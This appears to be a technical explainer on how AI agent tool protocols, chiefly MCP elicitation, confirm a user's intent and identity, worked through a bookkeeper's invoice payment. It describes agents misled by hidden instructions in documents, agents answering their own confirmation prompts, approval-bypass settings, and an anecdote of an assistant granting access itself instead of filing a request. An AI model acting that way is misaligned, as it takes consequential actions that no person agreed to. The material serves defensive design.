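# Confirming a user's intent and verifying a user's identity in AI agent tool protocols

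## The parties, the channels and four things a server may need to know

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, such as reading a file, deleting a record or paying a bill. Before carrying out an action with consequences, that software may ask the user to confirm it. Confirming a user's intent means establishing that a person wanted this action with these details. Verifying a user's identity means establishing that the person who answered holds the account that the action affects. A single click on "Yes" often has to serve as evidence for both, although either can be true without the other.

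Agents reach other software through shared protocols, and the most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, describes MCP as more widely adopted than its rivals. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP has its own mechanism for asking the user a question in the middle of an action, which its specification calls elicitation.

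### The parties

Maya keeps the books at a small company. She asks the assistant on her laptop to use the company's accounts server to pay Norte Ltd 1,850 euros for invoice 4417.

Maya is the user. The client is the application on her laptop that runs the agent, connects to servers and shows her any questions. The model is the language model that reads her message and proposes what to do. The server is the accounts program, which offers tools (named actions such as "pay an invoice") and carries them out. A separate authorization server signs people in and issues credentials. Maya signs in through the browser, which also opens any other web page in the process.

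The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the client further, into a host application and a small component inside it for each server. South uses "client" for the whole application. The host is responsible for enforcing consent. The full conversation stays in the host, which passes each server only the context it needs. The accounts server therefore receives the name of a tool and a set of arguments that a model wrote after reading Maya's sentence, but not the sentence itself.

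On an ordinary accounts website, Maya would instead find the invoice and press a button marked "Pay". South treats such a click as a clear, auditable grant of intent. An agent has to work out the intent from unstructured input, such as a typed remark, a scanned invoice with a voice command, or a forwarded email thread. The server receives only the result of that interpretation.

Real deployments have more parts than this. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes several possible clients, servers and authorization servers, plus the databases and outside services behind them. Maya's accounts server, for example, has to instruct a bank. The parties introduced above are enough to follow how a confirmation works.

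### One payment, step by step

Maya connected the assistant to the accounts server before she mentioned any invoice. During that first connection, the client sent a request without a credential, and the server refused it and directed the client to the authorization server. The client then opened a sign-in page in Maya's browser, where she signed in and approved the assistant's access. The authorization server sent the browser back to the client with a code, which the client exchanged for an access token, a string that it attaches to every later request to show which account it may act for. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) takes this sequence from OAuth, a family of standards that many websites use to give one application access to a user's account in another.

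The payment itself then goes like this:

1. Maya types her request. The client gives it to the model along with descriptions of the tools that the accounts server offers.
2. The model produces a tool call, which names the payment tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The client sends the call to the server with the access token.
4. The server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server and no other. It then looks up the account and what the account may do.
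5. The server pays the invoice, or it replies with a question for Maya first.
6. The server returns a result, the client passes it to the model, and the model tells Maya that the invoice is paid.

In the third step, the body of the message might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "invoice": "4417", "amount": "1850.00",
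      "currency": "EUR", "payee": "Norte Ltd"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": {"form": {}, "url": {}}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The last few lines list the kinds of question this client can handle, and a server must not send any other kind. The model wrote the arguments and the client attached the token, so nothing in the message comes directly from Maya.

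### What the access token establishes

Authentication establishes who someone is, while authorization determines what they may do. South writes that the question for any service is whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this person or organisation, at this time. Authentication answers the "who" part of that question, which for an agent covers both the software and the person behind it.

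The token settles part of this, because the server can use it to find the user's subject, the identifier that the authorization server gave the account (the "sub" claim in OAuth). Maya's might be "u-20931". The server should take the user's identity from the subject. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* forbids servers from relying on an identity supplied by the client without verifying it, since anyone can forge a line such as "I am joe@example.com".

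The token also carries scopes, which are named permissions, such as one for reading invoices and another for paying them. A scope usually covers a whole class of actions, so if Maya's token lets the assistant pay invoice 4417, it probably lets the assistant pay every other invoice her account can pay.

WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, illustrates the gap with an agent that calls a tool to delete a production environment. The user had signed in three hours earlier and the token still worked. The user had agreed to let an assistant help with some work, but nobody had agreed to that deletion. In *AI Identity*, a survey of identity standards for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) likewise complain that an MCP tool call carries no verifiable link to the consent that justified it.

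The token also doesn't show who is at the keyboard. It is a bearer token, so whoever presents it gets access, and Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone who captures one can replay it. In OAuth's terms, Maya is the "resource owner", the person whose money or data is at stake. The client acts for her, but only some of its messages come from her. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, warns developers not to treat the client as the resource owner.

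Some servers get less information than this. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server that runs as a local program on the user's machine takes its credentials from its environment, such as a key in a settings file. Requests don't carry a token, so the server uses whichever account those credentials give access to.

### In-band and out-of-band questions

An in-band question travels through the client that made the tool call, and the answer comes back the same way. In MCP this is form mode. The client builds a form from the server's description and returns what the user entered, so it can read everything in the form.

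An out-of-band question reaches the user by a route outside the client. In MCP's URL mode, the client opens a web address with the user's consent, and the user deals with the page directly, so the client doesn't see what Maya types or clicks there. The separation is incomplete because the client still handles the link. CIBA, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, doesn't need a link. As Otsuka and colleagues describe it, the agent sends a request to the service that signs the user in, and that service pushes a prompt to a device the user has already registered.

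MCP added form questions first, in the version of 18 June 2025. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) presented them as a new feature whose design might still change. Its simplest example was a request for a GitHub username, and it barred servers from using elicitation to request sensitive information. A user could accept, decline, or close the form without choosing, and the current version keeps those three outcomes. The version of 25 November 2025 added URL mode, which gave servers a permitted way to collect passwords and payment details, and to send users to sign in with other companies.

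The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol changed how a server's question reaches the client. Previously, the server sent the question as a separate request over a connection that both sides held open. Now the server answers the tool call with an "input required" result that contains the question (*Key Changes*, 2026). The client collects the user's answer and resends the original call with the answer attached.

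This made elicitation available to servers that keep no connection open. Supabase, a database company, runs such a server. In the July announcement, its head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, said elicitation had not been easy to support before. His two examples of its use were confirming the cost of a new project before creating it and confirming a query that would delete data.

In the July version, a server may ask the user a question only while it is processing a request from the client, which was previously just a recommendation. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced the release candidate in May, it explained that every question would therefore trace back to something that users "(or their agent)" had started. Since the agent may have started it, a question on Maya's screen shows that her client called a tool, but not that she asked for anything. The Model Context Protocol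 (2026) maintainers are aiming to release the next version on 30 March 2027, so these rules will stand for some months yet.

### Four separate claims

Before it pays Norte Ltd, the accounts server may need grounds for four claims:

1. Account: the request acts for Maya's account on the accounts server.
2. Agreement: some person agreed to a payment.
3. Holder: the person who agreed is Maya, who holds the account.
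4. Match: the payment that is about to run is the one that the person agreed to.

Intent consists of agreement and match, and identity consists of account and holder. Each of these four claims can be false while others are true, so evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the rest.

The accounts server could use the wrong account if it ignores the token's subject and reads the paying user from an email address among the tool's arguments. For example, the model copies in the address of Maya's colleague Tomas from an old message. Maya sees "Pay 1,850 euros to Norte Ltd for invoice 4417?" and says yes. The payment goes through under Tomas's account, even though a person agreed and the payee and the sum are right.

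A user's agreement can be missing even without an attack. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala recalls testing an assistant meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Similarly, an agent that read "Norte keep chasing us about 4417" as an instruction would pay the invoice without anyone's agreement, even though the token was valid and the account and invoice were correct.

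For the holder claim, suppose Maya goes to lunch and leaves her laptop unlocked. A colleague who owes someone at Norte a favour asks the assistant to pay the invoice and confirms when the question appears. The request is made for Maya's account, and the server pays exactly what the person at the laptop agreed to, but that person wasn't Maya.

The match claim can fail even when Maya herself answers the question. She is asked "Pay invoice 4417?" and agrees, thinking the amount is 1,850 euros. When the client resends the call with her answer attached, the amount in the arguments has changed to 18,500. Maya owns the account and gave the answer, but she did not agree to this payment.

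In three of these four cases, the server's log would show a valid token followed by a yes, so an investigator with only the log could not tell those cases apart from an ordinary payment.

Few actions need all four claims. To show Maya a list of open invoices, the server needs only the account. WorkOS remarks that nobody wants a confirmation prompt for a tool that only reads data. There is also a security reason to avoid such prompts, since South expects that as agents multiply, users will face thousands of authorization requests and start approving them by reflex. Vuppala would accept a signed-in session as enough for routine requests and ask for stronger proof when the risk is higher. That seems right, though each server's builder must still decide which of its tools are routine.

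### Who might be dishonest or mistaken

A "yes" can be good evidence of the user's intent or no evidence at all, depending on which parties the server's builder assumes are honest. There are five cases.

- **A misled agent.** The client works as its makers intended, but the model has taken an instruction from somewhere it should not have, such as hidden text in a supplier's PDF. Security engineers call this a confused deputy: a trusted component with real privileges uses them for the wrong party. Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth does nothing to prevent it, because the agent's credentials are in order. A confirmation can help, since an honest client will still put the real question to Maya. It stops helping if the agent can operate the screen and press the approve button itself. In that case, Vuppala writes, the record means nothing.

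- **A dishonest client.** It already holds Maya's token, and it carries every in-band question and answer. It could show her a harmless question in place of the real one, alter her reply, or send a yes without showing her anything. MCP gives the host the job of enforcing consent, but a remote server has no way to check from the messages alone that the host did it.

- **A dishonest server.** This may look like someone else's problem to the builder of an honest one. But Maya's client connects to other servers too, and one of them could imitate the accounts server's questions or try to obtain its tokens. Several of MCP's rules exist for this reason. Clients must make clear which server is asking, and since June 2025 they have had to name the intended server whenever they request a token, a rule that the Model Context Protocol (2025) maintainers added to stop malicious servers from obtaining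 access tokens. An honest server's questions have to work within the same restrictions.

- **Another user.** This person has a genuine account on the same server. He starts an action under his own account and gets Maya to finish it, for example by sending her a link that the server made for him. The server then deals with two real customers, both properly signed in, and can mistake one for the other.

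- **Someone at an unlocked machine.** The client is honest, the token is genuine, and the browser may still hold Maya's session. Encrypting or signing the messages between client and server does not help, because every message is authentic. The server can detect the substitution only by testing for something that Maya has and the visitor lacks.

Maya can be mistaken as well. She may misread the sum, or click through the fourth prompt of the morning without reading it.

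In the simplest confirmation that MCP offers, the client shows a form that reads "Pay invoice 4417, 1,850 euros, to Norte Ltd?", the reply is "accept", and the server pays exactly what it asked about. If the client is honest and nobody but Maya can reach her laptop, the server has reasonable grounds for all four claims, even if hidden text in a PDF prompted the agent to make the call. If a colleague could have been using the laptop, the server loses its grounds for the holder claim. If the client may be dishonest, the server also loses its grounds for the agreement claim, because perhaps no person saw the question, and in that case there is no agreement for the payment to match. The server then has grounds only for the account claim, which depends on the token the client had before it asked Maya anything.

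## Asking the user through the client

The builder of Maya's accounts server requires her approval for every payment, so when the call to pay Norte Ltd arrives, the server replies with a form-mode question.

### The messages for one payment

The exchange starts with the tool call shown earlier, which has the identifier 1. The client has to include its list of supported question types in every request, not just this one. The server replies:

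```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_payment": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Pay invoice 4417, 1,850 euros, to Norte Ltd?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "confirm": {"type": "boolean", "title": "Pay this invoice"}
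            },
            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.8fK2mQ"
  }
}
```

The server chose the label "confirm_payment" and will use it to find the answer later. The schema describes a form with one yes-or-no field. MCP limits forms to text, numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list so that clients can display them easily. The request state is a string that only the server can interpret. The client must return it unchanged, and the server must protect it against tampering if it affects what the server does.

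This reply ends the first call. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server doesn't have to store anything while Maya decides, because the next request contains everything it needs. That request may never arrive, and if Maya goes home without answering, the invoice stays unpaid.

Suppose she ticks the box and presses "Submit". The client sends the whole call again under a new identifier, with her answer attached:

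```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "invoice": "4417", "amount": "1850.00",
      "currency": "EUR", "payee": "Norte Ltd"
    },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_payment": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": {"confirm": true}
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.8fK2mQ",
    "_meta": {"...": "the same entries as in the first call"}
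  }
}
```

The server reads the answer, pays the invoice and returns an ordinary result. If the client leaves out an answer the server needs, the server should ask again instead of returning an error.

Code based on the May release candidate may use the wrong field names. The example in the Model Context Protocol announcement used "inputRequired" and a shorter format for the question, and neither matches the final specification. Servers written for earlier versions also need changes because the protocol's maintainers have made the new exchange compulsory.

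The client's maker decides what the form looks like, so a user might see a dialog box, a card in the chat or a line in a terminal. The Model Context Protocol specification requires every client to make clear which server sent the request, offer ways to decline and cancel, and let the user review and change the answers before sending them. The client should also explain what the server is requesting and why.

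### Accept, decline and cancel

Every answer contains one of three actions. "Accept" means the user submitted the form, and "decline" means the user explicitly refused. "Cancel" covers everything that ends the question without a choice, such as pressing Escape or clicking outside the dialog.

Neither a decline nor a cancel should lead to a payment, but the server should reply to the model differently in each case. After a decline, the server can report that Maya refused this payment, which gives the model a reason not to try again. After a cancel, Maya hasn't decided, so the server may reasonably ask her again later.

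A server can mistake "accept" for the user's consent. In the form above, Maya could leave the box empty and press "Submit", and the server would receive "accept" together with "confirm": false. A server that checks only the action would then pay an invoice she had refused to pay. Okta, which sells sign-in software, has an MCP server through which administrators manage users and applications. Its tests for deleting an application check that an "accept" with a false confirmation cancels the deletion (Okta, 2026).

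A builder can avoid the problem by giving the form no fields, so that Maya agrees by submitting it and refuses by declining it. This seems the better design for a plain confirmation, because she has only one way to agree and no box to overlook.

### Who can produce an "accept"

When Maya reads the question and agrees, the server receives the action "accept" and the value true. It can receive the same reply in several other ways.

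A server may suggest a default value for each field, and clients that support defaults should fill in the form with them. If the builder sets the default for "confirm" to true, Maya can send a yes by pressing "Submit" without looking at the box. This still shows that a person acted, but it is weaker evidence that she wanted the payment. A confirmation field should therefore have no default, or a default of false.

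A client can also answer questions from servers with a handler, a function that the client's developer writes. The client library runs it whenever a question arrives. The Ruby library documented in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* also resends the tool call automatically, so the rest of the program receives only the final result. The sample handler in that document accepts every question and gives the name "Alice".

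That is harmless in a demonstration about names, but similar code appears in examples with more at stake. AWS's *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway* contains sample clients that ask a server to delete a file named "important-file" from cloud storage. Several print the server's question and immediately return "accept" with the confirmation set to true. A developer who copies one of these gets a client that agrees to every deletion. Another sample collects the user's input but labels every reply "accept", so the user cannot decline.

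A setting can have the same effect. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, has an option called "dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox". According to the blog post *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (2026), turning it on makes the client approve every server question without asking anyone. The server receives no notice that the option is on.

Finally, the agent can answer the question itself. According to the documentation of the Model Context Protocol library for Python, a client that is an agent might ask the user or might generate the response automatically. The specification also allows for this, since it has the client gather the information "from the user or other sources". An automatic answer makes sense when a server asks for a GitHub username that the client already has on file, but not when it asks for confirmation of a payment, because the model would be approving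 its own proposal. Hidden text in a supplier's PDF that misled the model into calling the payment tool could also mislead it into approving the payment.

In all of these cases the server receives the same bytes:

```json
{"action": "accept", "content": {"confirm": true}}
```

No field records who or what produced the answer. The guide to the Model Context Protocol library for TypeScript describes the action as a record of what "the end user did", but it also explains that the answer comes from the client's handler. A server builder should rely on the second description. The library checks that an accepted answer fits the schema, but an automatic answer can pass that check. Timing helps only a little, because a reply after five milliseconds almost certainly came from software, but a reply after eight seconds could have come from Maya or from a model.

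An "accept" is therefore evidence of intent only as far as the server's builder trusts the client and the way its user has configured it. A company that supplies both the server and the client on every employee's laptop has good reason for that trust, but the builder of a public server that works with any client has much less. If another program, such as AWS's gateway, forwards questions and answers between the client and the server, the builder has to trust that program too.

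### The client's permission prompt and the server's question

Many clients ask for permission before they send a tool call. Maya's client might show "Allow the assistant to use pay_invoice?" with buttons for "once" and "always". This permission prompt is about what the agent may do. It can be confused with the server's question, "Pay invoice 4417, 1,850 euros, to Norte Ltd?", which is about a particular result.

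The permission prompt appears before the server has received anything, so the client can show only the tool's name, its description and the arguments the model wrote. The server can look things up before it asks the user, and include what it finds in its question. For example, it might find that Maya's company has already paid half of invoice 4417, or that Norte changed its bank details yesterday.

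The server can't treat the permission prompt as a confirmation, because the tool call doesn't record whether the client showed one. If Maya pressed "always" in March, her client may send October's payments without asking her. The client can't rely on the server's question either. The server already has the arguments, which may include private data, before it asks, and a malicious server could act without asking.

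A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive to help the client decide when to prompt the user. The blog post *Threshold based HITL in MCP* points out that these labels are only hints, because an untrusted server can label its tools falsely. It proposes that the server also count calls and ask for approval when the pattern looks unusual. For example, Maya's server could let small payments through but ask her about the tenth one in a minute. The post counts calls within a session, but the July version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so a server would now have to count calls per account.

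Codex CLI lets users switch off servers' questions without changing the client's own approvals, according to the blog post *MCP Elicitations in Codex CLI* (2026). When questions are off, the server receives an automatic decline, so a decline, like an accept, may come from a setting rather than from the user's answer to the question.

### Questions only while a request is open

Under the July rule, a server may ask a question only during a client's request. The specification allows this for only three kinds of request: calling a tool, reading a resource (such as a file the server offers) and fetching a prompt template.

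The rule stops a server that Maya's client isn't using from interrupting her, for example by showing a form that asks her to confirm her details while she is writing an email. It also helps anyone who investigates a suspicious question later, because the client can match each question to the call that led to it. The client must use the answer only when it retries that call, so it isn't allowed to attach a yes given for one request to a different request.

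However, the rule doesn't require the question to relate to the call. If Maya asks for tomorrow's weather, a hostile weather server can reply with "Your payment to Norte Ltd failed. Send it again?" Her best protection is the client's label, which should show that the question came from the weather server.

The rule doesn't limit the number of questions either. A server may put several in one reply and ask again each time the client retries. The Ruby, Python and TypeScript libraries stop after ten rounds by default. That prevents an endless loop, but a user who has seen nine forms for one call may well accept the tenth just to finish.

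### Clients that cannot show questions

Some widely used clients haven't declared support for forms, so a server can't send them one. A list in django-stateless-mcp's *elicitation forms and confirmations*, which its maintainers last checked on 10 August 2026, shows that GitHub Copilot in VS Code handles both forms and links, while the code editor Cursor handles only forms. Google's Gemini CLI returned the error "Method not found".

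The server's builder has to decide what happens with such a client. The django-stateless-mcp documentation notes that filling in a form and confirming an action need opposite solutions. If the server only lacks data, it can accept the data as an ordinary argument and carry on. If it lacks a confirmation, carrying on removes the protection the question was meant to provide. AWS advises servers to fall back on "default values or skipping the operation". Skipping a deletion is safe, but substituting a default value for the user's confirmation is unsafe.

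Okta (2026) added confirmation for destructive actions to its server in March. According to its current setup guide, deleting groups, applications or policies and deactivating or deleting users require explicit confirmation. If the client supports elicitation, it shows the administrator a dialog. Otherwise, the server returns a description of the pending action, and the language model is supposed to ask the user to confirm it.

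A copy of Okta's tests from early 2026, on the software directory Glama, shows how this worked for deleting an application:

1. The model calls the tool that deletes the application.
2. The server replies that it needs confirmation and names a second tool, "confirm_delete_application".
3. The model is supposed to ask the administrator.
4. The model calls the second tool with the word "DELETE" as an argument, and the server deletes the application.

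If the model skips the third step and never asks the user, the server still receives the same two calls. Requiring the word "DELETE" doesn't help, because the model can write it itself. This design slows the agent down and gives a well-behaved model a chance to ask, but gives the server no independent evidence that anyone agreed.

For users, that version of the server had no second step. Okta's (2026) tests require the server to deactivate or delete the user immediately if the client doesn't support elicitation or if the attempt to ask fails with an error. A fault in the confirmation system would therefore also have let the action go ahead unconfirmed. Okta's current guide describes the relayed question for users as well, which suggests that Okta has since changed this. An administrator who runs an older copy should check whether it still acts without confirmation in these cases.

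Smaller projects have made similar choices. The dcc-mcp library connects Model Context Protocol clients to 3D graphics software. When it can't ask the user, it can return values that the developer set in advance and mark the result as accepted. A separate message identifies these as fallback values, but a tool that checks only whether the user accepted would go ahead. The tests in git.supported.systems' *test elicitation* cover a server with a stricter option. By default, the operation continues if the question fails, but an administrator can set the server to require an answer before acting. Another setting sends the question as a desktop notification, outside the client, and treats no response as a refusal.

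Refusing is the right default for Maya's payment. The server could save the payment as a draft and send the model a message that Maya can approve it on the accounts website. This would take her an extra minute, but a mistaken payment might be impossible to recover.

### Agent2Agent and the Agent Client Protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for one agent to give work to another. It treats each piece of work as a task, whose state changes to "input required" when the agent doing the work needs an answer and to "auth required" when it needs a sign-in or a credential. MCP uses its "input required" result for both cases, so the client has to check whether each question is a form or a link.

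A2A has separate states for missing input and sign-in, which makes it easier for a calling program to send every sign-in to a browser and keep it away from the model. The separation provides no further evidence of the user's intent, because the calling agent may supply the missing input itself, and a completed sign-in gives the other agent access to an account without showing that anyone wanted a particular payment.

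The Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to editors. Before an agent runs a tool, it can send the editor a permission request that describes the tool call and lists options such as "allow once", "allow always" and "reject". The editor returns the user's choice, although it may also answer from the user's settings. The protocol has a separate message for asking the user questions, which its developers modelled on MCP's, with the same form and link modes. They declared it stable on 24 July 2026. A question can belong to a whole session, a tool call or a single request (Agent Client Protocol, *elicitation stabilized*, 2026).

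The agent therefore sends permission requests and other questions as different messages and receives an answer to each. In MCP, the client handles the permission prompt itself and does not send the outcome to the server. An agent that keeps records can log that the user chose "allow once", but it still relies on the editor to report the choice accurately.

### Testing whether a client asks a person

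A builder can find out how a particular client behaves with a test tool that asks a question, records the reply and changes nothing. It is worth trying the tool first in MCP Inspector, a testing program that draws each question as a real form, to rule out a fault in the server. The same tool can then run in the client under test:

1. Start a call and leave the keyboard. If an "accept" arrives while nobody is there, software produced it.
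2. Write a random word on a piece of paper, keep it off the computer, and have the form ask for it. The right word shows that somebody read the form and typed the answer.
3. Ask the real yes-or-no question, once without a default and once with a default of true. This shows whether the client fills in the yes by itself. A client could pass the paper test and still tick boxes automatically.
4. Submit the form, decline it and close it, in three separate calls. The server should receive "accept", "decline" and "cancel".
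5. Tell the agent in the conversation to approve all questions from this server, and repeat the call. The form should still appear and wait for a person.
6. Repeat the tests with "always allow" turned on for the tool and in any mode that lets the agent work unattended.

The results apply to one version of the client with one set of settings, and a server can't use them to identify the client that connects later. Each request may include the client's name and version, but the client supplies these itself, and any other program can send the same text. A company can restrict which applications receive access tokens for its server, which is a firmer limit than checking the name. Even then, someone could turn on automatic approval on Maya's laptop, and the server couldn't detect it.

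## Making the question describe the action that will run

Suppose the client is honest and Maya herself presses the button under the server's question. Her yes still may not show that she wanted the payment. The agent may have written the text on her screen and got it wrong. The text may be accurate but leave out a fact that would have stopped her. Or she may have pressed the button without reading the text. The server's builder can deal with the wording in code, but has to test for inattention because it doesn't show in any message the server receives.

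### When the agent writes the text

The agent's words can end up in a server's question quite innocently. A developer might give the payment tool an extra argument called "summary", have the model fill it in, and copy it into the question, because the model has read the whole conversation and writes a friendlier sentence than a template would. Maya then sees:

> The assistant would like to settle the outstanding Norte invoice, as discussed. Go ahead?

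The server can't tell whether this summary is true. If the model wrote 4471 instead of 4417 in the invoice argument but the summary still described the Norte invoice, Maya would agree to pay that invoice and the server would pay a different one. Researchers have also shown that agent-written approval text can misdescribe the action that runs. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) adapts a requirement from digital signatures to address this problem.

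A digital signature is calculated from the bytes of a file, but the signer sees only what a program displays from those bytes, which can differ from what the signature covers. For example, a contract might contain a date field that the program fills in each time it opens the file, so the words on the page change while the signature stays valid. The requirement that the display faithfully match the signed content is called "what you see is what you sign." Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, meet this requirement by having their own screen. The wallet's secure chip sends the transaction details straight to that screen, so software on the computer can't alter them on the way.

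With an agent, the component that writes the description is the one that an attacker may have misled. Weng therefore gives the job to a mediator, a separate program that observes the action itself and treats anything the agent wrote about it as untrusted. A system has what Weng calls consent integrity if it meets four conditions for every action with consequences:

1. Truthful rendering: the mediator computes the description from the action, not from the agent's account of it.
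2. Faithfulness: the description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or whether the action destroys something for good.
3. Trusted path: the description reaches the person, and the answer comes back, over a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer.
4. Binding to execution: a yes to one action never lets a different action run.

Maya's accounts server is well placed to achieve truthful rendering because it both writes the question and makes the payment. Faithfulness is also achievable, since only a few facts about an invoice payment matter and the server can look up most of them. "Pay invoice 4417?" would be truthful but not faithful, because it leaves out the amount and the payee.

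The server can't provide a trusted path for a form-mode question, so it has to rely on the client for one. To meet the binding condition, the server has to check that the resent call is for the payment described in the question, for example by comparing a digest of the arguments.

### A prototype for shell commands

Faithfulness is much harder when the action is a shell command, as it often is for coding agents. Weng wrote a prototype in about 500 lines of Python to test how well a program could explain such commands. It checks each command for dangerous behavior, such as sending data to another machine, and describes what it finds to the user. If it can't work out what a command does, it marks the command "uninspectable" and requires that the user be prompted. Weng's realistic goal is therefore weaker than the ideal in the four conditions. The system may report that it can't explain an action,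 but it must never present a dangerous action as safe.

Weng tested the prototype on two public collections that other people had compiled. GTFOBins catalogues ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands. The prototype named a specific danger in 405 of them and marked 792 as uninspectable. It would have shown the user no warning for the other 10.0%. A few of those commands only did something harmless, such as creating a folder, so the 10.0% isn't a count of successful attacks. The second collection, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0% of them as uninspectable.

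Both results depend on the prototype's list of trusted tools, whose commands can pass without a prompt. Every silent pass used a tool on the list, and nearly all the uninspectable normal commands used a tool that wasn't on it. Shortening the list would stop more abuses but interrupt users even more often. Weng cut silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by making the prototype recognise more kinds of danger. But Weng thinks a program that examines only the command can't avoid the trade-off between stopping abuses and interrupting users.

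The prototype analyses commands, describes them and binds each approval to one exact command. Weng specified the trusted path to the user and the software that would force every action through the mediator, but built neither. The 90.0% detection rate therefore applies only if every command reaches the analyser. The tests included no commercial agents or human users, so they did not measure whether people would understand the warnings.

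The practical lesson for server builders is to offer narrow tools. A payment tool with separate arguments for the invoice and the amount doesn't need an analyser. A server whose tool runs any database query is in much the same position as Weng's prototype. It can sometimes work out the effect first, for instance by counting the rows a query would delete, and ask "Delete 12,408 customer records?" instead of showing the query. When it can't, it should state that in the question.

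### A better question for Maya's payment

The safest way to write the question is to collect the details of the payment in one record, generate the question from that record, and give the same record to the code that pays:

```python
payment = {
    "invoice":      invoice.number,
    "amount":       args["amount"],
    "currency":     args["currency"],
    "payee":        supplier.registered_name,
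    "to_account":   supplier.bank_account,
    "from_account": company.current_account,
}
question = describe(payment)   # uses no text from the model

# later, if Maya accepts and the details have not changed:
bank.pay(payment)
```

The server finds the invoice by its number and takes the payee's name from its own supplier records. If the model supplied a different name, the server should reject the call before it asks Maya anything. She would then see a question like this:

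> Pay €1,850.00 to Norte Ltd, account ending 3072?
>
> This will pay invoice 4417 today from your current account ending 8841.
>
> Norte's bank details changed yesterday. You have never paid this account.
>
> You can't cancel this payment once it is sent.

The amount and the payee come first because a client might cut off the end of a long message. The warning about bank details should appear only when it applies, since people stop noticing a warning that appears with every payment. The question leaves out the notes on the invoice because Norte wrote them, and a note such as "already approved by finance" would look like a statement from the accounts server.

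*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the content of a question matters. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four versions of an approval screen and received 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
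| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranges from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People also refused slightly more legitimate requests as the screens became more detailed. Even with the best screen, they approved nearly a quarter of unsafe requests, in a test where half of all requests were unsafe and they had good reason to be suspicious.

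In one of the study's scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong. The version of the request that worked best quoted the user's restriction, showed the exact action, stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and let the reader open the evidence for this.

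A server can follow only part of this model. Maya's accounts server can't quote her original sentence, which stayed in the client, but it can quote a spending limit that she set on the accounts website. It can also add up its own actions, as in "This is the third payment to Norte today, €5,550.00 in total." But if the agent exports invoice rows from the accounts server and then sends them through a mail server, the mail server has no record of where the rows came from, so only the client, which handles both calls, could warn her.

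Poor questions may also lead users to stop reviewing later ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval. The paper concludes that frequent and uninformative prompts drive people to that setting. Once Maya has turned it on in her client, she may not see even a well-worded question.

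### How often people approve what they should refuse

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%. A careful reader would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates don't prove that users aren't reading. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which could mean they read plans more closely or that plans are wrong more often.

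To tell whether users read permission prompts or approve them out of habit, researchers have to insert a request that users should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

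Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to introduce, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. Maya would probably take more care with her company's money. Low stakes are less likely to explain the drop during the session, because the testers had just as little at stake at the beginning. The drop may still overstate the effect of repetition if the people who reached 50 prompts were hastier from the start.

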